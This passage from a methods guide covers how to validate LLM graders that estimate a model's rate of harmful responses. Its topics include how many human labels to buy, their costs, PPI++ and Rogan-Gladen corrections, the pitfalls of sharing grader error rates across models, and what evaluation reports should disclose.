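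In a comparison between models, the length adjustment should apply to the grader's errors, and each model should keep its own mix of short and long responses. If one model refuses briefly and another complies at length, length is part of the difference in safety, so holding it constant could hide a real difference in how often the models produce harmful responses.

A later version of the paper, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, uses the fitted regression to simulate results without a particular bias. To estimate the rate of harmful responses, evaluators could similarly use a regression to predict the human label for every response from the grader's verdict and the response's length, then average the predictions. That average is wrong if the regression has the wrong form. Using the predictions instead of the raw verdicts in PPI++ largely removes this risk, because PPI++ corrects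 their average error with a random validation sample.

All the examples in *Skewed Score* use simulated data, so they demonstrate the method but don't show how large length effects are in practice. With only 100 labelled long responses, of which about 15 would be harmful, a regression can't estimate the shape of the length effect in any detail. With so few labels, separate estimates for short and long responses are easier to check and rest on fewer assumptions.

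## How many labels to buy and what they cost

Before buying any labels, evaluators can work out how many they need from the decision that depends on the harmful rate. Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 10% of its responses are harmful. If the true rate is 8%, as in the invented corpus, a margin of error of 5 percentage points is too wide to show whether the rate is below 10%. A margin of 0.2 points would cost a great deal and is narrower than the decision requires.

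### From the margin to a number of labels

For a random sample of human labels without a grader, the number needed is

labels = 1.96² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / margin²

A margin of 2 points at a true rate of 8% takes 3.84 × 0.0736 / 0.0004, or 707 labels. The formula divides by the square of the margin, so halving the margin to 1 point takes four times as many labels, about 2,830. Evaluators don't know the true rate in advance, but they can use the rate in the tuning set or, more cautiously, the highest rate they consider plausible. If several labels share a request, evaluators should multiply the total by the factor for clustered samples given earlier.

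A margin of 2 points looks like enough to tell 8% from a limit of 10%, but it would do so only about half the time. Whenever the estimate came out above 8%, the interval would include 10%. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, plan for the chance of reaching a conclusion, which statisticians call power. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the formula is

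labels = (1.96 + 0.84)² × true rate × (1 − true rate) / distance²

where the distance is the gap between the true rate and the limit. Here it gives about 1,440 labels, twice as many as the margin alone would suggest.

Reporting the grader's sensitivity can also take more labels than reporting the harmful rate. Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 10 points requires 62 harmful responses, and a random sample needs about 770 responses to include that many.

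### The share of labels that a grader saves

The grader's verdicts reduce these numbers by an amount that depends on R², the squared correlation between verdicts and human labels (ρ² in the formulas for PPI++). It measures how much of the variation in the labels the verdicts explain. Chen, Guo and Li derive a simple rule for a corpus much larger than the sample:

labels with grader ≈ labels alone × (1 − R²)

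A grader with an R² of 0.5 halves the number of labels needed, and one with an R² of 0.1 reduces it by a tenth. In the invented corpus R² is 0.42, so 400 labels with the grader give the same precision as about 690 without it, or 673 with the earlier allowance for a corpus of only 10,000 responses.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calls this a two-stage design, with machine ratings for every item and human ratings for a subsample. If the subsample is random, Kim's variance formula can be solved for the number of labels:

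labels with grader = labels alone × (1 − R²) / (1 − R² × labels alone / corpus size)

| Margin | Labels alone | With grader, 10,000 responses | With grader, unlimited responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ± 4 points | 177 | 103 | 102 |
| ± 3 | 315 | 184 | 182 |
| ± 2 | 707 | 421 | 408 |
| ± 1 | 2,828 | 1,854 | 1,632 |

The last column is a minimum, because no amount of machine grading can reduce the number of human labels needed below (1 − R²) times the number needed with human labels alone. In one of Kim's examples, a study needs the precision of 100 human ratings. Doubling the machine ratings from 200 to 400 reduces the human ratings required from 33 to 25 if R² is 0.8, but only from 95 to 92 if R² is 0.1. In Chen, Guo and Li's simulations, most of the gain was achieved once the unlabelled pool was 10 to 20 times the size of the labelled sample.

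Even a very good grader can save far fewer labels when the pool of unlabelled items is small. Chen, Guo and Li planned a study of the proportions of two cell types, for which one predictor had an R² of 0.97. By the rule of thumb, the study would need 97% fewer labels, but with only 500 unlabelled cells the number needed fell from 785 to 325, a reduction of 59%.

The table's numbers are for future responses. Estimating the harmful rate among the 10,000 responses already collected, with a margin of 1 point, takes only about 2,200 labels without the grader and 1,400 with it.

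All these savings assume PPI++ or the equivalent stratified estimate. For the invented corpus, an interval 10 points wide takes 66 labels with PPI++, 114 with labels alone and about 160 with the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues estimate that Rogan-Gladen needs about 200 labels for an interval narrower than 10 points when the grader flags 30% of responses and has 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. That figure doesn't carry over to other cases, because a grader with 70% specificity flags 30% of responses even if none is truly positive. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and they cut the interval off at zero, which removes its lower half. The figure also looks too low for the case it describes. With 100 positive and 100 negative labels, their formula gives an interval from 0 to about 13 points, and getting below 10 takes about 180 of each.

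### Why rare harm leaves little to save

The formula for yes-or-no verdicts shows why R² falls when harm becomes rarer:

R² = (harmful share of flagged − harmful share of passed) × Youden's J

In the invented corpus, the share of labels saved is (0.582 − 0.018) × 0.75, or 0.42. Youden's J is never above 1, so a useful grader can't save a larger share of labels than its precision on the corpus. As harm becomes rarer, precision falls and the saving shrinks.

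In the next table, the invented grader's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed, and the required margin is a quarter of the true rate, for example 2 percentage points when the true rate is 8%.

| True harmful rate | R² | Labels alone | With grader, 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.56 | about 250 | about 110 |
| 8% | 0.42 | about 710 | about 420 |
| 2% | 0.18 | about 3,010 | about 2,610 |
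| 1% | 0.10 | about 6,090 | about 5,820 |

At a rate of 1%, people would have to label more than half the corpus with or without the grader. A team in that position should consider a wider margin or look for a grader with far fewer false alarms.

Chen, Guo and Li found the same pattern in real skin cancer data. Melanoma appeared in 1.8% of 33,126 images, and the study had to detect a shift of 1 point. That would take 1,334 diagnoses using labels alone. Three predictors with AUROC values of 0.72, 0.79 and 0.83 lowered the number to 1,299, 1,310 and 1,296 respectively, each a reduction of less than 3%. All three were fairly good at ranking a melanoma above a harmless lesion, yet R² stayed below 0.05. AUROC does not change with prevalence, so it doesn't show when a condition's rarity keeps R² low.

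### An uncertain R² in the plan

Evaluators have to estimate R² from a pilot, and Kim warns that they will buy too few labels if they overestimate it. The risk is considerable when harm is uncommon. A pilot of 100 responses from the invented corpus would contain about eight harmful ones. The estimate of R² would be 0.70 if the grader happened to catch all eight and raised three false alarms, but 0.27 if it caught five and raised five false alarms.

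An evaluator who relied on the first figure would buy 221 labels expecting a margin of 2 points, but would get a margin of 2.7. Kim suggests planning with a deliberately low R², or repeating the calculation over a plausible range. Another option is to buy human labels for a random first batch, recalculate R² using the final grader, and then buy the rest. The first batch can count towards the validation sample, provided the evaluator chooses the number of additional labels based on the margin still needed and doesn't stop because the current estimate looks good.

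The formulas are also less reliable for very small samples, and Chen, Guo and Li found the approximation weakest below about 25 labels. In their simulations with 20 labels and a very accurate classifier, the planned power was about 10% too high. Rare harm calls for more than 25 labels, just as it calls for more than Arawjo's minimums.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that even the best correction doesn't always let a grader save many labels. They start from a result similar to the earlier one for large samples. With a random set of labels and yes-or-no verdicts, no unbiased estimator has a smaller variance than PPI++ with the best weight, so a grader can multiply the effective number of labels by at most 1 / (1 − R²).

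They then show that R² is at most 0.5, and the factor at most two, if

0.5 ≤ grader's agreement with the human labels ≤ evaluated model's score

In a safety test, the model's score is its share of safe responses. The condition is that the grader makes at least as many errors as the model gives harmful responses. Both counts include the harmful responses the grader missed. Subtracting these from both leaves at least as many false alarms as correct flags, so the grader's precision is at most 50%. The limit then follows from the formula for R², because the first difference can't exceed 0.5 and J can't exceed 1.

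Dorner and colleagues were considering new models that outperform their graders, and they describe the condition as the grader being no more accurate than the model it evaluates. That description can mislead for harmful content. Harm is rare, so a grader can recognise it much better than the tested model avoids it and still meet the condition. With the invented grader's error rates, precision falls below 50% when the true rate of harm is under about 5.9%.

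The invented corpus falls just outside the condition because the grader agrees with people on 93.8% of responses, more than the 92% on which the model is safe. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to graders that make fewer errors than the model. If the grader makes ε times as many errors as the model, the maximum factor is 2/ε. Here ε is 620 / 800, so the limit is about 2.6, while the actual factor is 1.7. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would have an R² of 0.78 on this corpus and could multiply the effective number of labels by 4.5.

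High agreement doesn't guarantee any saving. A grader that flagged a random 8% of the invented corpus would agree with people on 85% of responses and, on average, give the correct harmful rate. But its R² would be zero, so its verdicts would add nothing to an estimate from human labels.

Dorner and colleagues ran tests on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbots' answers. They found factors above two only when a strong model graded a much weaker one. Using the grader's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the grader, the factor slightly exceeded two for a model 5% less accurate but stayed below two for models of similar or greater ability. Stratified sampling also rarely raised the factor above two, compared with stratified sampling of human labels alone.

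Developers can still save more than this limit in several ways. Grading may be much easier than the task itself, as when the grader only has to check whether a response contains working code for an attack. A developer may have enough labelled data to train a specialised grader. The limit also doesn't cover designs that choose which responses to label according to the grader's likely errors.

Later work reaches the same basic conclusion in new settings. Chen, Guo and Li describe 1 − R² as a fundamental limit when estimating an average from predictions. In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) study leaderboards where people choose the better of two models' answers and the platform uses earlier votes to pick the next pair. They prove that, with an imperfect grader, the platform must keep sampling some human comparisons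 of every pair at random to keep its intervals valid. In their simulations, a grader still reduced evaluation costs by up to 53%, because the platform could shift comparisons towards cheaper models.

### Hours, wages and the full budget

The cost of labelling is the reading time multiplied by the hourly wage and the number of people who read each response, plus the cost of making the labels usable. Long responses take up most of the reading time. Suppose a short response takes 3 minutes and a long one takes 15, enough to read 3,000 words once at 200 words a minute. A random sample of 400 from the invented corpus contains about 280 short responses and 120 long ones. Each annotator then needs 14 hours for the short responses and 30 for the long ones, so the long responses take 68% of the time but make up only 30% of the sample.

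Dev and colleagues published times and wages for their pilot with non-expert graders. Administrative assistants took about five hours to grade 47 essays (6.4 minutes each), and research assistants took about four hours to grade 48 biology answers (5 minutes each). The times assumed for the invented corpus average 6.6 minutes, which is plausible given the pilot, although grading an essay differs from searching a long response for harmful passages.

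The assistants earned $60 an hour before institutional overhead, or $6.40 per essay and $5 per biology answer. On the crowd platform Prolific, the recommended pay was $12 an hour, and a 33.3% fee raised the cost to about $16 an hour. The table applies these two rates to assumed hours for a validation of the invented corpus.

| Item | Hours |
|---|---|
| Two annotators label the 400 responses | 88 |
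| Two annotators label 100 responses for tuning | 22 |
| Training, 3 hours each | 6 |
| An adjudicator settles 40 disagreements, half of them long | 6 |
| Breaks and support, 10% of the hours above | 12 |
| Total | 134 |

The total is about $8,000 at $60 an hour and $2,100 at Prolific's rate. Having a third person read every response would add 44 hours, not counting breaks. Chemists or security specialists may cost several times as much as assistants.

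Combining labels from crowd workers and experts can reduce the cost. Dorner and colleagues note that their results apply to any imperfect rater, including crowd workers whose labels differ from an expert's. Evaluators can therefore use cheap human labels in place of an LLM grader's verdicts and have experts label a random subset. The same rule gives the saving, with R² now measuring how well the cheap labels predict the experts' labels.

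### Allocating labels when they differ in price

Neyman allocation assumes that every label costs the same. When prices differ, the best allocation makes the reduction in variance per dollar equal across strata, instead of the reduction per label. With the earlier symbols and a cost of c per label, that reduction is about W² × σ² / (n² × c), which gives

labels in a stratum ∝ size × spread / √cost

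A stratum's sample size should be inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per label, so if labels cost four times as much, the sample should be half as large, other things being equal. If the estimate uses the grader's verdicts, the spread is σ × √(1 − R²), where R² is the share of the variance in the human labels that the verdicts explain.

In the invented corpus, this remaining spread is 0.297 for long responses, about twice the 0.147 for short ones, which raises the best sampling rate for long responses in proportion. But a long response takes five times as long to label, which lowers that rate by a factor of √5, or about 2.24. The best plan therefore samples long responses at 0.9 times the rate for short ones.

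| Design | Short / long labels | Hours per annotator | Margin for long | Margin overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random | 280 / 120 | 44 | ± 5.4 points | ± 2.0 |
| By length, ignoring cost | 214 / 186 | 57 | ± 4.3 | ± 1.9 |
| The same proportions in 44 hours | 165 / 143 | 44 | ± 4.9 | ± 2.2 |
| By length and cost | 299 / 116 | 44 | ± 5.5 | ± 2.0 |
| By length, verdict and cost | 235 / 129 | 44 | ± 4.8 | ± 1.7 |

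With 400 labels each, the design that ignored cost looked slightly better than random sampling, but it takes 13 more hours per annotator. When both designs are limited to 44 hours, it does worse than random sampling. The design in the last row divides each length group into responses the grader flagged and responses it passed, then applies the rule. It reaches the narrowest overall margin with only 364 labels, so using the grader's verdict to choose responses helps much more here than adjusting for cost.

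Kim's results, which assume that all labels cost the same, also suggest that stratifying brings modest gains. In one example, two equal groups of 500 items have R² values of 0.8 and 0.3, and the study needs the precision of 200 human ratings. The best plan takes 33 ratings from the first group and 61 from the second, for a total of 94. Sampling both groups at the same rate takes about 101. This is a fairer comparison than the one Kim makes, with a valid but badly chosen plan that takes 195. Across Kim's comparisons with a single rate, stratifying saved at most 12.9%, when R² was 0.8 in one group and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when the values were 0.6 and 0.3.

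### What "a thousand times cheaper" leaves out

Dev and colleagues calculate that GPT-4.1 graded the 47 essays for $0.19 in 10 seconds and the 48 biology answers for $0.16 in 16 seconds, at prices from July 2025. That made it about 1,500 times cheaper than one non-expert and 900 to 1,800 times faster. At Prolific's rate, the model was about 400 times cheaper on both tasks. (The report gives 726 for the essays, but its own costs of $79.90 and $0.19 give about 420.)

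The ratio compares the cost of producing one more grade. It leaves out the cost of checking how good the grades are, because experts had already graded every item in both sets. Dev and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a new task without expert grades would need extra data collection.

In the invented corpus, one non-expert would need 1,100 hours to read all 10,000 responses, at a cost of $66,000. At the essay price, the grader would cost about $40, which is over 1,600 times cheaper, though long responses would cost somewhat more. The human labels add $8,000, so the machine-graded evaluation is only about eight times cheaper than having one person read everything.

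Even that comparison overstates the grader's savings, because most evaluators would have people label a random sample rather than read everything. Without the grader, it takes 673 labels to match the precision of 400 labels with it. Those 673 labels would cost about $10,800 on the same assumptions if the labellers needed no tuning set. The grader then saves about a quarter of the budget, or about a third if the labellers would need the tuning set anyway to settle the rubric.

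### When to label by hand alone

A grader pays for itself when the labels it saves are worth more than the work of setting it up. For a large corpus, the condition is roughly

R² × labels needed without a grader × cost per label > cost of tuning and running the grader

The left side is small if the evaluation can accept a wide margin. For a margin of 4 points, the invented grader saves only 74 labels, fewer than the 100 in the tuning set. For a margin of 2 points, it saves 286. With two readers per response, those 286 labels would cost about $3,800 at $60 an hour but only $1,000 at Prolific's rate. A few days of an engineer's time could easily cost more than $1,000. The case for a grader is stronger when the labels come from expensive experts, provided the grader predicts their labels as well as it predicts cheaper ones.

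Labelling by hand also makes sense when the corpus is small. To estimate the harmful rate of 500 existing responses to within 2 percentage points, people would have to label 293 of them without the grader and 225 with it. Saving 68 labels rarely justifies building and checking a grader.

When harm is very rare, a grader may barely reduce the number of human labels needed in a simple random sample, however large the corpus is. It would be a poor purchase for that purpose, but it may still be worth running to find harmful responses for people to study or to choose which responses they label.

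## Comparing models, reusing a validation and reporting it

A team that tests ten models can apply error rates measured on one model's responses to the other nine only if the grader errs equally often on every model's responses. That is a strong assumption, because models refuse in different ways and write at different lengths, and the coin-flip audit found graders slightly more accurate on larger models' responses. Labeling 400 responses from each of the other nine models would avoid the assumption, but it would cost about $56,000 at $60 an hour.

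### What shared error rates do to a comparison

If the grader has the same error rates on both models, the Rogan-Gladen estimate of the difference between them is the difference in flagged rates divided by Youden's J. The false positive rate cancels out, which makes the interval narrow. Fiedler proves that PPI++ cannot avoid the division by J. If all the human labels are for one model's outputs, PPI++ gives an unbiased estimate of another model's rate only when its weight λ equals 1/J, and it is then identical to Rogan-Gladen.

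When the error rates do differ, the new model's corrected rate is wrong by

[true rate × change in sensitivity − (1 − true rate) × change in specificity] / J

where the true rate is the new model's, each change is the new model's value minus the labelled model's, and J comes from the labelled model.

Suppose models A and B both respond harmfully 8% of the time. Model B often explains at length why a request is dangerous, and the grader mistakes some of those explanations for harmful content. People have labelled only model A's responses.

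| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 8% | 8% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 95% | 92% |
| Flagged rate | 11.0% | 13.8% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 8.0% | 11.7% |
| Corrected with each model's own error rates | 8.0% | 8.0% |

If the grader's specificity is 3 points lower on model B's responses than on model A's, B can look almost 50% more harmful than A. With 10,000 responses from each model and 400 labels from A used to correct both, the estimated difference is 3.7 points with a margin of 1.4, so an evaluator would confidently report that B is less safe. PPI++ with 400 random labels for each model gives a difference centred on zero with a margin of 3.0 points. Using A's labels for both models gives a margin about half as large because it ignores the possibility that the grader's error rates differ between them.

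Estimating this difference to within 2 points would therefore require about 940 labels per model. Evaluators can reduce that number by labelling both models' responses to the same requests, since a request that elicits a harmful response from one model often does so from the other. If the errors in the two corrected rates had a correlation of 0.3, the margin with 400 labels per model would fall from 3.0 to 2.5 points. With this design, a bootstrap needs to resample requests and keep each request's two responses together.

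### A confident difference with the wrong sign

Fiedler tested shared error rates on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions, and Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B graded them. The graders received each model's reasoning without its final answer and judged whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key replaced human labels.

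The error rates were estimated on a random third of the questions. In the shared design, the estimates used only Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma 3 a new one with no labelling budget. The PPI++ column uses the same total number of labels, split between the two models. The table gives Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Subject and grader | True | Raw verdicts | Shared error rates | PPI++ |
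|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Mistral Large | +4.8 | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +4.8 | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.3 | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.3 | −3.8 (−7.0 to −0.7) | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |

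Gemma 3 did better than Qwen on biology, but with Mistral Large as grader, the shared correction put it 33 points behind. The raw verdicts were much closer to the truth. Most of the error came from the difference in sensitivity, because Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. With both models' error rates, the formula above gives an error of about −46 points in Gemma 3's accuracy, and the actual error was −52.

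Separate Rogan-Gladen corrections removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++ estimated the direction of the difference correctly but not its size. With twice as many labels, its biology intervals missed the true difference with both graders. A single unlucky draw of questions may explain both misses, since both graders' corrections relied on the same labelled answers.

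Fiedler also tested law and engineering. Across the four subjects and two graders, the shared correction's interval contained the true difference in two of eight cases, no better than the raw verdicts. The PPI++ interval, using the same number of labels, contained it in seven.

Simulations with a true gap of 5 points gave similar results. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw verdicts, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels for each model stayed close to 95% coverage throughout.

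The graders in these tests judged whether answers were correct, not whether content was harmful. The same arithmetic applies to harm because it needs only a yes-or-no label and a yes-or-no verdict, but the size of the errors doesn't carry over. These graders were weak, and about three quarters of the answers were correct, so sensitivity had roughly three times the weight of specificity in the error formula. When harm is rare, specificity has far more weight than sensitivity.

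### The difference in J as a warning

Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with an interval. On biology, the difference was a clear warning against sharing error rates between models, because Mistral Large's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's. The check failed on maths, where the intervals for the difference included zero with both graders, yet correcting with shared error rates still produced a high-confidence gap between two nearly equal models. An interval that includes zero is therefore necessary but not sufficient for sharing error rates.

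The difference in J is even less useful as a warning when harm is rare. With 400 random labels for each of models A and B, its margin of error is about 0.20, while the real difference is 0.03. The margin is this wide almost entirely because each sample contains only about 32 harmful responses. Comparing specificity directly is more informative, but the margin of error there, 3.6 points, is still too wide to establish the 3-point difference that caused the false result.

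A grader can also have the same J on two models but different error rates. If the grader had 85% sensitivity and 90% specificity on a third model's responses, J would still be 0.75. With a true rate of 8%, the grader would flag 16% of that model's responses, and correcting this figure with model A's error rates would give an estimate of 14.7%. Evaluators should therefore report both error rates for each model as well as J.

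### When a validation stops applying

A validation applies to one grader on one corpus. Later changes that affect the responses or the human labels are more expensive to check than changes that affect only the grader's verdicts.

| Change | Why the old error rates may be wrong | Cheapest recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Grader version | The new version may judge borderline cases differently | Run it on the old validation sample and recount the errors |
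| Grader prompt or threshold | Either change can alter many verdicts | Do the same, but buy fresh labels if the old ones guided the choice |
| Rubric | Some human labels now follow the wrong definition | Relabel a random part of the old sample, then the rest if labels change |
| Responding model | The new model may refuse or comply in a style the grader misreads | Label a small random sample of its responses |
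| Attack tuned against the grader | The attack favours responses that the grader gets wrong | Label a random sample of the attack's final responses, including those the grader passed |
| Response length | Errors often increase in long responses | Compare the lengths, then label fresh responses in the groups that have grown |

Checking a new grader is cheap because the human labels still apply. At the price per essay given earlier, new verdicts on 400 responses would cost less than $2. Evaluators who use a commercial grader can rerun it regularly on the same responses to catch changes that the provider doesn't announce. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) offers software that generates stress tests for a given grader model and rubric. These tests can quickly show that a new grader is unstable, but they can't replace error rates measured on the corpus.

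Evaluators need new human labels when the responding model changes. Suppose they draw 220 random responses from a new model with a harmful rate of 8%, and people judge about 200 of them harmless. If the grader's false positive rate were still 5%, the grader would wrongly flag about ten of those 200. It would wrongly flag 16 or more only 4% of the time, so a count that high is good evidence that the false positive rate has risen. If that rate had doubled to 10%, the count would reach 16 or more about 86% of the time.

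The same sample provides much less information about sensitivity, because it contains only about 18 harmful responses. If sensitivity had fallen from 80% to 60%, a test at the 5% level would detect the fall only 44% of the time, so passing the recheck doesn't establish that the old error rates still apply.

Estimating the new model's rate from the fresh labels is usually better than reusing the old error rates. Reusing the error rates from 400 old labels gives a Rogan-Gladen margin of 3.2 points for a single model. About 160 fresh random labels give the same margin with PPI++, without assuming that the grader's error rates are the same for both models. With all 220 labels from the recheck, the margin is 2.7 points.

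A reusable labelled set still makes sense for quick, provisional checks, such as screening frequent updates to the same model. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot of about ten harmful and ten harmless responses, then choosing the mix for the full set that should give the narrowest interval. For the grader in the invented corpus, the best mix for a set of 400 is about 345 harmless and 55 harmful responses. This gives a margin of 3.1 points, compared with 3.8 for equal numbers.

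### What to report, and why

Readers can judge a corrected rate, and decide whether its error rates might apply elsewhere, if the report gives:

1. The quantity estimated, including whether it describes the existing corpus or future responses and whether it counts responses or requests. A grader's error rate per request can be much higher than its error rate per response.
2. The rubric, along with the grader's exact version, prompt, settings and threshold. Nobody can repeat the measurement without them.
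3. The sampling design, the weights and the treatment of missing verdicts. Unweighted rates from a stratified sample can be badly wrong.
4. The four counts in the two-by-two table, separately for each stratum. Readers can then recalculate every measure and catch mistakes such as the wrong denominators in Said and Sani's error rates.
5. Agreement between the human labellers before adjudication, and how many cases the adjudicator decided. Mistakes in the human labels otherwise look like grader errors.
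6. Both the flagged rate and the corrected rate, with the name of the estimator, so that readers can see how much depends on the correction.
7. The sources of variation in the interval. Fiedler lists the choice of test items, the choice of labelled items and repeated runs of the grader. Evaluators should add the choice of requests if they generalise beyond the ones tested.
8. Results and error rates for each model and length group, with intervals. Errors in different groups can cancel in the overall rate and still distort comparisons.

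If space is short, the counts for each group are the most useful item to report, because readers can use them and the sampling design to work out most of the other items. When the error rates are very uncertain or clearly differ between models, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim and warns against picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

### What institutes ask for and what developers disclose

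In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published guidance called *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network tells outside evaluators to validate a language-model grader against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests prediction-powered inference. It also asks them to report uncertainty, label versions clearly and keep logs of the grader's work. But the guidance mainly covers capability tests. It excludes refusal tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, although rates of harmful responses usually come from these tests.

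Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose of an evaluation and to document its metrics, datasets and protocols. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. For an automated grader, the checklist covers which model did the grading, how it worked, and whether anyone compared it with human graders or other automated ones.

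Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one evaluation, another eight were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. Reporting also varied within the o3 report, where one benchmark at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria and another met 8 of 22. The checklist does not cover red-teaming either, so these results can't show how well developers report on graders of harmful responses.

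OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) treats its classifiers differently from the graders that test them. The classifiers label text under a policy that the user supplies. OpenAI gave them several policies at once and compared their output with reference labels. The larger classifier matched the labels for every policy on 46.3% of texts, and it reached an F1 of 82.9% on a public moderation dataset.

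OpenAI advises against using the classifiers as chatbots, but it then tested how safely they behave in that role, using separate language-model graders. The report gives no error rates for these graders and no confidence intervals or sample sizes for the scores. On threatening harassment, the larger classifier responded safely 76.7% of the time, compared with 83.2% for the model it was built from. Readers can't tell how much of the 6.5-point gap comes from sampling or grader errors. The classifier's own accuracy figures don't help, because they describe a different grader and different texts.

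OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts. Like the GPT-5.6 card, it warns against comparing scores with those in earlier cards. Scoring every model with the current grader removes the effect of grader changes, but that grader may still make more errors on one model's responses than on another's.

Anthropic's system cards make similar comparisons, describing Claude Opus 5 as performing comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 on tests of harmful requests, user wellbeing and related areas. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic updated its multi-turn tests on tracking and surveillance and judged overall performance comparable to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Findings that two models are comparable need intervals just as much as findings that they differ. With 400 labels for each of models A and B, a real gap of 2 points would usually go undetected.

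*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, points out that the evaluators in Anthropic's alignment assessment came largely from the same model family as the model they assessed, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Human labels on responses from several model families would show whether a grader is more lenient towards its own family.

### A specimen results paragraph

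For the invented corpus, a report could present the 400 labels used earlier to illustrate the corrections in a table like this:

| Response length | Flagged, harmful | Flagged, harmless | Passed, harmful | Passed, harmless | Corrected rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, up to 1,000 words | 14 | 8 | 1 | 252 | 5.1% (3.3% to 6.9%) |
| Long, over 1,000 words | 14 | 12 | 7 | 92 | 16.1% (10.4% to 21.7%) |
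| All | 28 | 20 | 8 | 344 | 8.4% (6.2% to 10.6%) |

The accompanying paragraph could read:

> We estimate that the model responds harmfully to 8.4% of requests like those tested (95% interval 6.2% to 10.6%). We drew 10,000 requests at random from the request pool and collected one response to each. The grader returned a verdict on every response and flagged 11.0%. The appendix gives the grader's version, settings, prompt and rubric, all of which we fixed before drawing the validation sample. Two annotators labelled a simple random sample of 400 responses without seeing the verdicts. They disagreed on 40 (kappa 0.50), and an adjudicator judged 11 of those harmful. Against the final labels, the grader's sensitivity was 78% (62% to 88%) and its specificity 95% (92% to 96%). It missed one of 15 harmful short responses and seven of 21 harmful long ones. We corrected the rates with PPI++, giving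 every labelled response equal weight. The intervals account for the grader's errors and the random sampling of requests and labelled responses, but not for mistakes in the final human labels. We have not tested whether these error rates apply to other models or attacks.
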